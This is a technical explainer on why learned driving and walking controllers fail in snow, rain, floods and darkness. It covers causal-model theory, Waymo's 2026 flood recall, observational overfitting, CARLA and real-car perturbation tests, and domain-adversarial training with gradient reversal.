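Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The announcement gives no error rates.

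### What a controller has to know in order to adapt

Snowy roads are white and slippery, but whiteness doesn't make them slippery, and a road painted white might have plenty of grip. A controller that slows down for anything white will do well only as long as the white roads are the slippery ones. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent able to adapt to a wide range of domain shifts must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which others.

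A network of variables represents the environment, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities for each variable given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. A domain shift is an intervention on the network, such as forcing the road to be icy. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for that domain.

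The theorem assumes that the best policy depends on the domain. If one policy were best everywhere, the agent could follow it without knowing anything about causes. The braking example meets this assumption because the best braking point depends on grip. A change in appearance can meet it too, since the best rule for daylight images may be wrong for dark ones.

Under this and one further assumption, Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks, one can reconstruct every arrow and probability among the variables that affect the utility from the best policies under all "local" interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove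 the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under such shifts.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a driver who can't see the ice slows down whenever the chance of ice exceeds 10%, and an observer wants to know the driver's estimate, p, of the chance of ice on an ordinary day. The observer tells the driver that someone will ice the road on a fraction q of days, chosen at random, so the total chance of ice is q + (1 − q)p. If the driver starts to slow down when q reaches 5%, then 0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10, and the observer can infer from the driver's decisions alone that p is about 5.3%. The observer can find the arrows in the causal graph in a similar way, because a driver who understands ice will slow down on hearing that someone has iced the road, but not on hearing that someone has painted it white.

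The theorem doesn't cover driving a car. It also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the utility by changing the environment, which is true of labelling a photograph but not of steering. This assumption excludes Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to them, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but did not prove it in that paper.

The theorem also requires the agent to do well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment. A controller that copes with rain and snow but little else could have learned much less than a full causal model. The theorem does not show that training with a reward will produce such a model, or where in a neural network to find it.

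Richens and Everitt give an example in which labelled data from the source domain fit equally well whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Unlabelled data from the target domain can in principle show which is true. For winter driving, this suggests caution about any method claimed to handle all road conditions after training on images alone, since images without driving provide little information about how snow affects grip.

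### Walking robots on snow

Researchers have tested learned controllers for legged robots on real snow. Many of these robots measure the ground ahead with depth sensors and also use proprioception, the sensing of their own joints and movement. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki et al., 2022) describes how snow causes errors in a four-legged robot's map of the terrain. Snow can look like an obstacle, or reflect so much light that it leaves a hole in the map. The depth sensors may also report the top of soft snow as solid ground, and the legs then sink through it. When the robot slips, its estimate of its own movement becomes inaccurate, so it puts new measurements in the wrong place on the map.

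A false surface is harder to deal with than a hole in the map because the map still looks complete. A depth sensor measures the height of a surface but not its firmness, so rock and powder snow can give the same reading even though the best step is different on each.

Miki and colleagues' controller combines the map with proprioception and relies more on proprioception when the map is unreliable. They first used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" controller with information a real robot would lack. They then trained a "student" to imitate the teacher using imperfect sensor data. They put the student on the robot, which walked on snow and completed its outdoor tests without a fall.

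Later work has tested more extreme surfaces. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) put a learned controller on the Elspider-Air robot, which walked on an ice rink and in deep snow. In an indoor test on oil-coated plastic, with more plastic around its feet, the robot reached its target speed of 1 m/s within 0.3 seconds and rolled from side to side by less than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees). The outdoor photographs and video show that the robot can cross ice and snow, but not how often it would fail.

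Vegetation causes similar trouble. In *LIPM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Perceptive Locomotion in Bipedal Robots* (2025), dense grass interfered with a two-legged robot's depth camera, and the robot stepped on the edge of a stair but recovered its balance. On a slope with slippery fallen leaves, it stopped following its speed command until it was stable. This was a sensible response to the change in dynamics, because maintaining speed was no longer the best action.

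*VB-Com* (2025) takes a more explicit approach with humanoid robots, using one policy with vision and one without. It switches to the blind policy when faulty perception disrupts walking, but the robot then has to touch the ground before it can adapt to it. This limitation matters more at high speed, when a robot has little time to correct a bad foothold. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, used reinforcement learning to train a four-legged robot that briefly reached 6 m/s while dropping down from obstacles.

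A robot can also build its map by touch. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) presents a state estimation method, which does not involve reinforcement learning, that treats every footstep as a measurement of the ground's height. In soft snow, it should record where the foot came to rest rather than where the surface appeared to be, but it can't measure ground the robot hasn't touched.

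Cars can rely less on touch than legged robots can. A robot may only stumble when it detects soft snow by stepping in it, but a car that detects low grip by braking at 20 m/s may already be too close to an obstacle to stop.

### The Waymo floods of 2026

Floodwater reflects its surroundings, hides the road beneath it and can carry a car away. Waymo's taxis repeatedly had trouble with flooded roads in 2026.

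On April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio entered a flooded lane, and the water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods*, 2026). The road had a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The car responded wrongly to water it had detected, although it may not have been able to tell how deep the water was.

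Waymo restricted its service the same day and decided on a recall on April 24. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that cars would avoid places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on May 11 in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The final remedy was still under development, and NHTSA required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

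The interim measures didn't prevent the next incident, on May 20, when an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo said the flooding came before any National Weather Service alert, one of the signals it uses to decide where cars can operate. Operating limits can only help if the company knows in time that conditions have changed.

The journalist Rachael Knudsen, a passenger in another car, got stuck three times on one journey that day. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the car first pulled over into a flooded church car park and later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then went under a bridge in the lane with more water, while other cars were getting through more easily in the next lane. Knudsen thought the car couldn't sense the water ahead. That would explain its normal speed, but the car may also have detected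 the water and estimated that it was shallow.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service and, on May 22, announced pauses in Texas because of forecast storms. The Washington Times (2026) listed Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, although Claims Journal had reported that the San Antonio service had been suspended since late April. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also listed Nashville. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Waymo also stopped using freeways while it worked on software for construction zones and for detecting flooded roads.

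Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain on November 18, and the problem with Waymo's cars was often that they stopped. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one stopped in front of water spouting from the street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars had become stranded, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Another passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and remote operators tried for half an hour before they could move it to the right-hand lane. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

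Uncertainty about the depth of water can lead a car to drive into deep water or to stop at water it could cross. If a car stops more readily, it will enter fewer dangerous floods but block more passable roads. Reducing both errors requires better information about the water, perhaps from maps of the road surface or from watching other cars cross. Waymo may have made its cars more cautious after San Antonio, but the incidents alone aren't enough to establish that.

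On November 23, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before expected storms arrived. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms" (2026) noted that the company was still testing its cars in snow, although it had launched in Denver in September.

### The part reinforcement learning plays at Waymo

Waymo trains its driving system with several methods, including reinforcement learning in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The company also finds poor driving in its recordings from real roads, generates better alternatives and trains the system on those. It trains large models first and then transfers their abilities to smaller ones that can run in a car.

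A separate program in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that this program also uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, along with fixed limits based on physics and traffic law. Reinforcement learning therefore contributes to both the driving system and the checks on it, but Waymo doesn't specify how much in its descriptions.

Waymo could simulate floods before the San Antonio incident. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that generates camera and lidar data. Its examples included snow-covered streets and a flooded cul-de-sac. The announcement doesn't show that Waymo had trained its cars to handle floods, or that the simulator reproduced the force of water on a car.

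The recall documents do not attribute the San Antonio failure to reinforcement learning or any other method, and the cause field in the report to the regulator is blank. Because the car had detected the water, the fault may have been in how the system judged the danger, planned a path or checked that path.

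## Why a change of appearance makes a learned controller fail

Learned controllers often fail at dusk or after light snow even when the camera still shows where the lane is. This happens because training rewards any cue that works in the source domain, including cues that weather can remove. When such a cue changes, the encoder produces features outside the range the policy was fitted to. The policy still turns them into a steering command, and that command can move the car to a position where the camera images differ even more from those seen in training.

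### Paint and grass

In the lane-keeping model, the controller removes a fifth of its measured offset at every step. Suppose it can measure the offset x from the painted line and from the edge of the grass verge, and steers on a mixture of the two:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.2[w p(t) + (1 − w) g(t)] + 0.05

Here p and g are the offsets read from the paint and the grass, w is the share given to the paint, and 0.05 m is how far a steady curve pushes the car outwards at each step. In summer both readings equal x, so the bracket equals x whatever w is. The car settles where the correction matches the push, at 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 m. A controller that uses 10% paint and 90% grass takes the same actions in summer as one that uses only paint, so it earns the same reward.

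Then snow settles on the verge but melts on the road. The controller detects no grass edge, so g is zero and the correction shrinks to 0.2wx.

| Share of paint | Offset on the curve, summer | Offset on the curve, snow | Time to halve an offset on a straight road, snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0.3 seconds |
| 50% | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 seconds |
| 10% | 0.25 m | 2.5 m | 3.4 seconds |

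A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If its controller relies on the paint for only 10% of its steering and on the grass for the rest, the car crosses the line on a curve about 1.5 seconds after the grass disappears. The tyres have as much grip as before, but the car moves as if it had lost nine-tenths of its steering. On a straight road the same controller still returns the car to the centre, though slowly, so a test without curves would probably miss the fault.

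A reading of zero is a fairly mild failure. If the controller mistakes a smear on the windscreen for the grass edge, g stays constant, say at 0.1 m, because the smear moves with the car. On a straight road the car then settles where 0.1x + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, which is 0.9 m off centre on the other side.

### Why training does not prefer the paint

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave this problem its name. A policy overfits to observations when it relies on properties of the image that have nothing to do with the dynamics. They write the observation in version θ of an environment as

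φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where f depends on the state in the same way in every version, g_θ depends on it in a way specific to one version, and h combines the two. The paint corresponds to f and the grass to g_θ. In a linear control problem with a single training version, they showed that a whole family of mixtures of the two parts is optimal. Across all versions, only the policy that ignores g_θ is.

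Training ends at one of these mixtures, and the strength of the signals can determine which. Suppose the grass edge, a broad band of contrasting colour, produces a signal of 3x in the network, while the thin painted line produces x. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its signal. If both weights start at zero, the grass weight grows three times as fast as the paint weight. It also multiplies a signal three times as large, so the grass has nine times the influence of the paint, which is the 90% and 10% mixture.

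Song and colleagues proved that, in a one-step form of their problem, gradient descent from random starting weights can't remove the version-specific part. In experiments on the longer problem, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of version-specific inputs. Adding linear layers narrowed the gap, even though they didn't let the policy represent anything new. A camera image usually has far more pixels of scenery than of lane marking, so driving looks like an unfavourable case.

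### Fragile cues in video games

Song and colleagues also found the problem in policies trained by reinforcement learning to play *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving right. The policies relied on the timer on the on-screen scoreboard, which tracked progress well because the levels ran the same way each time. A policy that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target reward in training. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

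In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good estimate of the ball's height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that policies can learn to follow the paddle instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) shows a policy with the maximum score in training that moves the wrong way and misses the ball when the opponent is invisible. An explanation map had suggested that the policy was playing properly, but such maps mark the parts of the image that influence the action without showing what the policy uses each part for.

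An agent's score could fall after a change simply because the game has become harder. To rule this out, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 2025) tested changes meant to make Atari games easier or keep them equally difficult, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. About 130 people practised the original games and then played the altered ones, and their scores rose in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

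Many of these changes affected the rules of the game as well as its appearance, so the colour changes are a closer comparison to weather. Policies that received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels were barely affected by new colours, but most still failed when the gameplay changed. Dusk might similarly have little effect on a driving policy that received lane positions instead of an image, as long as the program that finds the lanes still worked at dusk.

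### A wrong command without a warning

A policy network multiplies its features by weights, adds them up and produces a command, without checking whether the features resemble those from training. Suppose a feature stayed between −1 and 1 in training and glare raises it to 6. If the last layer limits the steering output to the range from full left to full right, the result may be close to full lock, which is still a valid command.

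An engineer could set an alarm for a feature of 6, but the paint-and-grass failure is harder to detect. When the car is 1 m off centre in the snow, the mixed reading is 0.1 m, which is common in summer. A paint reading of 1 m with a grass reading of zero is unusual, but a controller that passes on only the mixture loses that information.

A controller can perceive a scene correctly and still respond badly. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compared seven recent learned driving models on pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic, but one included an unfamiliar element, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The average success rate fell by 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. On a blocked road, a model with cameras and lidar correctly detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to drive at full speed. When a wall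 blocked the road, usually printed with a picture of a road, the scores of the four best models fell from near-perfect to zero.

These tests show that a driving model may have no cautious fallback behaviour for unfamiliar scenes. They did not involve weather, and the benchmark includes no results for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

### How errors build up

Two seconds after snow hides the grass, the controller with 10% paint is 1 m off centre. If the camera loses sight of the painted line from there, nothing counteracts the curve and the car drifts outwards at half a metre per second. This second error is caused by the car's new position, whereas the first was caused by the snow.

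The recordings used to train a controller by imitation contain few examples of recovery from mistakes. Suppose the controller has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each step of a 100-step drive, and that once off course it keeps making mistakes until the end. The expected number of mistakes is about 0.001 × 100²/2 = 5, compared with 0.1 if it recovered after each one. A test on recorded images would give the same error rate in both cases because the recorded car never goes off course.

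The error can grow much faster than that. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. It proves that in some imitation problems, the ratio of the controller's error in use to its error on the expert's recordings grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth. For example, a 1 cm error that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.3 m after 100 steps.

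The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. The expert's corrections for one would destabilise the other, so a policy that imitates the expert closely will destabilise one of them. This worst-case result applies to smooth policies with simple randomness, and also to reinforcement learning from fixed recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations.

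A controller that learns by driving can practise recovering from its own mistakes, but much of this practice comes early in training. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits* that a policy visits fewer kinds of situation as it improves, and that this creates misleading cues. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the exit of the same colour. A good policy takes a different route for each colour, so the agent can then infer the signal's colour from its location instead of remembering it.

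Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then added ice that pushed them from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct exit, although they had seen the signal and had memory to store it. Similarly, a driving controller that always reached a junction at the same distance from the kerb might learn to use that distance to decide when to turn.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure from one caused by new observations or dynamics, because the new positions were also possible in the original environment. Snow could cause both failures, first by changing the image and then by pushing the car off its usual path. A strong gust on a clear day could cause a failure just by pushing the car off that path.

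*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in driving policies trained by imitation. In the recordings, a car that is standing still usually stays still at the next step, so the policy learns to link low speed with not accelerating. It then stops too often and has trouble starting again. A needless stop could therefore last much longer than whatever caused it.

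### The first CARLA results

The 2017 paper *CARLA* compared controllers in familiar and unfamiliar weather and in familiar and unfamiliar towns. They trained in one town and four kinds of weather, with two other kinds kept for testing. An episode was a success if the car reached its goal in time, even if it hit something on the way. The success rates were:

| Task | Controller | Training conditions | New weather | New town | Both new |
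|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Imitation | 95% | 98% | 97% | 80% |
| Straight | Reinforcement learning | 89% | 86% | 74% | 68% |
| One turn | Imitation | 89% | 90% | 59% | 48% |
| One turn | Reinforcement learning | 34% | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| Navigation | Imitation | 86% | 84% | 40% | 44% |
| Navigation | Reinforcement learning | 14% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Navigation with traffic | Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
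| Navigation with traffic | Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The paper concluded that new weather was easier than a new town. This clearly holds for the imitation controller and for a third system with separate programs for perception, planning and steering. It holds for the reinforcement learning controller only when driving straight. On routes with one turn, new weather alone halved that controller's success rate, and on the longer tasks it rarely succeeded under any conditions.

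CARLA's developers repeated the tests three times in 2018 with a newer version of the simulator. On straight routes, the reinforcement learning controller succeeded in 88% of episodes in training conditions, 79% in the new town and 74% in new weather, so the change of weather now lowered its success rate more than the change of town. On routes with one turn, it succeeded in 24%, 14% and 16% of episodes, respectively.

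The difference between the two controllers may have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. The imitation controller trained on artificially altered copies of its images and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. The reinforcement learning controller did neither. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) has since reported much higher scores for reinforcement learning, with 100% success on all four tasks in both towns for two versions of its controller.

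### What varied training can and cannot do

*CARLA*'s explanation is that the controllers had trained in several weathers but only one town. The paint-and-grass example supports this. Let a be the response to paint and b the response to grass, and suppose the best total response is 0.2 in every season. In summer, a + b must equal 0.2. If training also includes snow that hides the grass, a alone must also equal 0.2, so b must be zero and the reward now favours responding only to the paint.

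Varied training works only if some training condition makes the fragile cue fail. Rain and sunset leave the grass visible, so a controller could train in both and still depend on it. The CARLA test weathers were also close to the training ones. One was soft rain at sunset, and the controllers had trained in both rain and clear sunsets. Codevilla and colleagues describe the new weathers as derivatives of the old. The simulator offered only midday and sunset lighting, so the test did not include darkness. The results show that varied training can prepare a controller for similar weather, but not that weather is harmless. Some later studies used a harder test. Delavari and colleagues, for example, describe training in mild conditions and testing in heavy rain or at sunset.

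Training in two conditions may not be enough either, because a network could learn one rule for green verges and another for white ones, and then fail on a verge covered in brown leaves. To measure how many separate rules a network could hold, Song and colleagues showed it only the part of the observation that differed between versions of a task. One network could learn 30 versions of a control task but not 50. Another could learn two but not five, although it had slightly more parameters.

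A fragile cue may not have to fail very often during training for a controller to learn not to rely on it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied AI agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, some of which learned to choose a tool from superficial cues in the prompt. They largely stopped doing this when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. That figure comes from a text task and may not apply to camera images.

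### Darkness, rain and combined changes

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, separated the effects of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained policies by imitation and tested them in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, so errors had little time to build up.

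Moving from day to night reduced success by 31% on average, as did moving from countryside to city. Moderate rain reduced it by only 7%. The direction of the change also mattered, since moving from night to day reduced success by 67%. The largest drop from a single change was 85%, from autumn to spring. The autumn policy had learned from a single recording, which may explain part of that drop.

The loss from two changes together was not the sum of their separate losses. Night and city together caused a 29% loss, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because street lighting restored some of the edges that darkness had removed. Going from spring to summer and from day to night at once caused an 81% loss. A company therefore can't estimate the risk of a rainy night by adding the loss from rain to the loss from darkness.

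The largest improvement came from replacing the encoder. Mallak and Maalouf took large image networks that other groups had trained on broad collections of pictures, froze them so that driving data couldn't change them, and trained only a small policy on their features.

| Image features | Average success in changed conditions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretrained features | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
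| Vision transformer, no pretrained features | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| DINO, frozen | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| CLIP, frozen | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2, frozen | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

A likely reason is that the pretrained networks had been trained on pictures taken in many kinds of light, so a night scene produced features closer to those of a day scene. The policy could still have relied on a fragile cue among those features.

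DINO and CLIP add little delay and would fit into a control loop of ten steps a second. BLIP-2, which gains two percentage points over CLIP, is too slow for such a loop. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 47 m while BLIP-2 processes one image, more than the 29 m the car needs to stop on a dry road.

Mallak and Maalouf also report success rates of 45.4% with 5 spring training recordings, 52.4% with 5 summer recordings and 57.2% with 14 summer recordings. Less than half of the improvement from the first result to the last therefore came from having more data. When one factor changed, a policy trained in winter snow succeeded in 98% of episodes, against 65% for a policy trained on the same number of summer recordings. This advantage mostly disappeared when two or three factors changed.

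### Mud, raindrops and glare on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested a camera-based steering model in a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The model had learned by imitation from 150 drives along the same 450 m route, which has three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. They drove at 20 km/h, three times in each condition. They also tested a second version that they had fine-tuned on the original images plus copies with artificial disturbances.

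| Condition | Original model: runs completed | Share of the route covered in failed runs | Fine-tuned model: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | none failed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 43% to 60% | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 35% to 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% | 3 of 3 |

The original model completed 1 of 12 runs in difficult conditions, and the fine-tuned model completed all 12. With only three runs per condition, the rate for each condition is rough, but the overall difference is far too large to be luck. The original model could drive the route, so the conditions caused its failures. Most of them were probably due to the changed image. Wet tyres have less grip, but they should still have had more than enough at 20 km/h.

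The fine-tuned model had also seen about twice as many images. Fine-tuning a third model for equally long on undisturbed images would have shown how much of the gain came from the disturbances. All the tests took place on the training route, so they don't show how either model would drive in the rain on an unfamiliar street.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also checked whether offline tests could predict failures on the road. They applied artificial disturbances to recorded images, measured how much the steering output changed, and then applied the same disturbances to the moving car's camera stream. Larger offline errors tended to go with more failures, with a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But none of the five worst cases offline were among the five worst on the road. One image filter caused very little offline error but still led to a collision near the end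 of the route.

The lane-keeping model shows how this can happen. Suppose a test uses recordings of a car 0.25 m off centre on the curve. The correct response is 0.05 m per step, but the controller with 10% paint gives 0.005 m in the snow, an error of 0.045 m. A second controller responds correctly on average but has a random error of 0.045 m at each step. Both have the same mean squared error offline, because it measures the size of the errors but not whether they all push the car the same way. On the road, the first controller ends up 2.25 m from the normal path, while the second wanders by about 0.075 m around it.

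Tests with artificial weather can be misleading on the road too. The original model finished its run with the strongest artificial raindrops but failed all three runs with real raindrops. The run with artificial drops used a shorter part of the route, which may explain some of the difference.

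## Adversarial feature learning: how it works and what it achieved

In summer, a controller that steers by the grass verge earns the same reward as one that steers by the painted line, so an engineer can't tell from summer driving which cue a controller uses. Camera images from snowy roads could help show the difference, even without labels or rewards. Adversarial feature learning uses these images to train the encoder until a domain classifier can only guess which season an image came from.

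### The origin in image classification

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, developed the method for image classifiers. They trained on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from a target domain. A label predictor used the encoder's features to predict what an image showed, and a domain classifier used them to predict which domain it came from. Training improved both predictors, but changed the encoder to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. Researchers now call this design a domain-adversarial neural network.

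In one experiment, the source images were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the target images were digits blended with patches of colour photographs. People can still read the blended digits easily, but a network trained only on the plain ones got more than two in five wrong. The accuracies in the target domain were:

| Source and target | No adaptation | With domain classifier | Trained on labelled target images |
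|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits to digits on photographs | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Computer-generated numbers to photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Photographed house numbers to plain digits | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs to photographed signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

The method failed to adapt from plain digits to house numbers, the reverse of the third row. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest this happened because a network trained on plain digits gave the two domains clearly separate features from the start. House numbers are more varied, so a network trained on them already mixed the two domains' features. By the same reasoning, a driving controller trained in several kinds of light might adapt to rain more easily than one trained on a single sunny afternoon.

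### The objective for a driving policy

In the reinforcement learning version, the policy π takes the place of the label predictor, and rewards take the place of labels. Let F be the encoder, and let D(F(o)) be the probability that the domain classifier D gives to observation o having come from the source domain. Training looks for

min over F and π, max over D, of  L_RL + λ( E_source[log D(F(o))] + E_target[log(1 − D(F(o)))] )

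L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and falls as the return in the source domain rises. It depends on the encoder and the policy but not on D. The first term in the bracket averages over source observations and the second over target observations. Each term is 0 when D assigns probability 1 to the correct domain, and becomes more negative as that probability falls.

Training D raises the value of the bracket, and training the encoder lowers it. If D always assigns 90% probability to the correct domain, the value is 2 log 0.9, or −0.21. If D can do no better than 50%, the value is 2 log 0.5, or −1.39. The weight λ sets how much the bracket counts in the encoder's training relative to the driving objective.

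The best possible classifier gives a feature value f the probability p_S(f)/(p_S(f) + p_T(f)) of coming from the source domain, where p_S and p_T are the frequencies of that value in the source and target domains. A value three times as common in the source domain as in the target gets 75%. With this classifier, the bracket equals 2J − 2 log 2, where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. J is 0 if they are identical and log 2 if they don't overlap at all. Lowering the bracket against the best possible classifier therefore makes the two feature distributions more alike.

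For example, the paint-and-grass controller has a single feature, the mixed reading, which takes a share w from the paint and the rest from the grass. Suppose the offsets in the recordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 m in both seasons. In summer the feature's standard deviation is also 0.3 m, whatever w is. In snow the grass reading is zero, so the standard deviation shrinks to 0.3w, and a classifier can use the difference to tell the seasons apart.

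| Share of paint | Spread of the feature, summer | Spread of the feature, snow | Accuracy of the best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 m | 0.03 m | 90% |
| 50% | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 66% |
| 100% | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 50% |

The three controllers have the same L_RL in summer, so even a small λ is enough to make training favour the paint. An encoder that produced zero for every image would also reduce the classifier to guessing, but the car could no longer steer, so L_RL would rise. The example works only because the offsets had the same distribution in both sets of recordings, which may not be true of real recordings.

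### Gradient reversal

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that lowers a loss. The domain classifier's loss, L_D, is the bracket with its sign changed. D's own weights should lower this loss, while the encoder's weights should raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky achieved both at once with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and D. When features pass forward through the layer, it leaves them unchanged. When the gradient passes back through it, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ:

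R(f) = f,  dR/df = −λI

where I is the identity matrix. No real function has both this value and this derivative, so they call R a "pseudo-function", but it takes only a few lines of code. The encoder's weights θ then change by

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_RL/∂θ − λ ∂L_D/∂θ)

where μ is the step size. Suppose that increasing one encoder weight would raise the driving loss at a rate of 0.1 and the domain classifier's loss at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so the update increases the weight. It accepts slightly worse driving in the source domain in exchange for features that reveal less about the weather. Without the minus sign, the total would be 0.25, and the update would make the domains easier to tell apart.

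In the longer journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the reversal layer multiplies the gradient by −1, and λ weights the domain loss instead.

### One training round

For a controller that trains in sunshine and has to work in rain, one round could run as follows:

1. The current policy drives in the sunny domain, and the program stores each observation, action and reward.
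2. The program draws a batch of these sunny records and an equally large batch of rainy images from a stored collection. The rainy images need no rewards, actions or labels, and they don't have to show the same places as the sunny ones.
3. The encoder turns both batches into features.
4. The program updates D so that it distinguishes the two sets of features better.
5. The program updates the policy and the encoder to lower L_RL on the sunny batch. Only this step uses rewards.
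6. The program updates the encoder with the reversed gradient from D, using both batches.

With gradient reversal, the last three steps take a single backward pass through the network. After training, the engineer discards D. The car then runs only the encoder and policy, so adaptation adds no computation at run time.

*Invariance Through Latent Alignment* (2021) describes a slightly richer setting, in which the agent itself acts in the target domain and records both its actions and its observations, but still receives no reward.

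### What the classifier's accuracy should be

If alignment succeeds, the domain classifier D is right about half the time on batches with equal numbers of images from two domains, and its average loss is log 2, or about 0.69 per image. With four domains, it is right about a quarter of the time. Ganin and Lempitsky recommend monitoring D's error together with the error on the source task, because adaptation usually worked best when D's error was high and the source error was low.

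An accuracy of 50% can also mean that D is too small or poorly trained. A stricter test is to freeze the encoder after training, train a new classifier on its features, and measure the classifier's accuracy on images that weren't used to train it. *BEACON* (2026) reports such a test for robot policies trained on data from two simulated domains with different textures. With plain joint training, a new linear classifier made no errors, so the features completely revealed the domain. With *BEACON*'s method, which isn't adversarial, the classifier's error rate was 13% in a block-stacking task and 41% in a task with a mug, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

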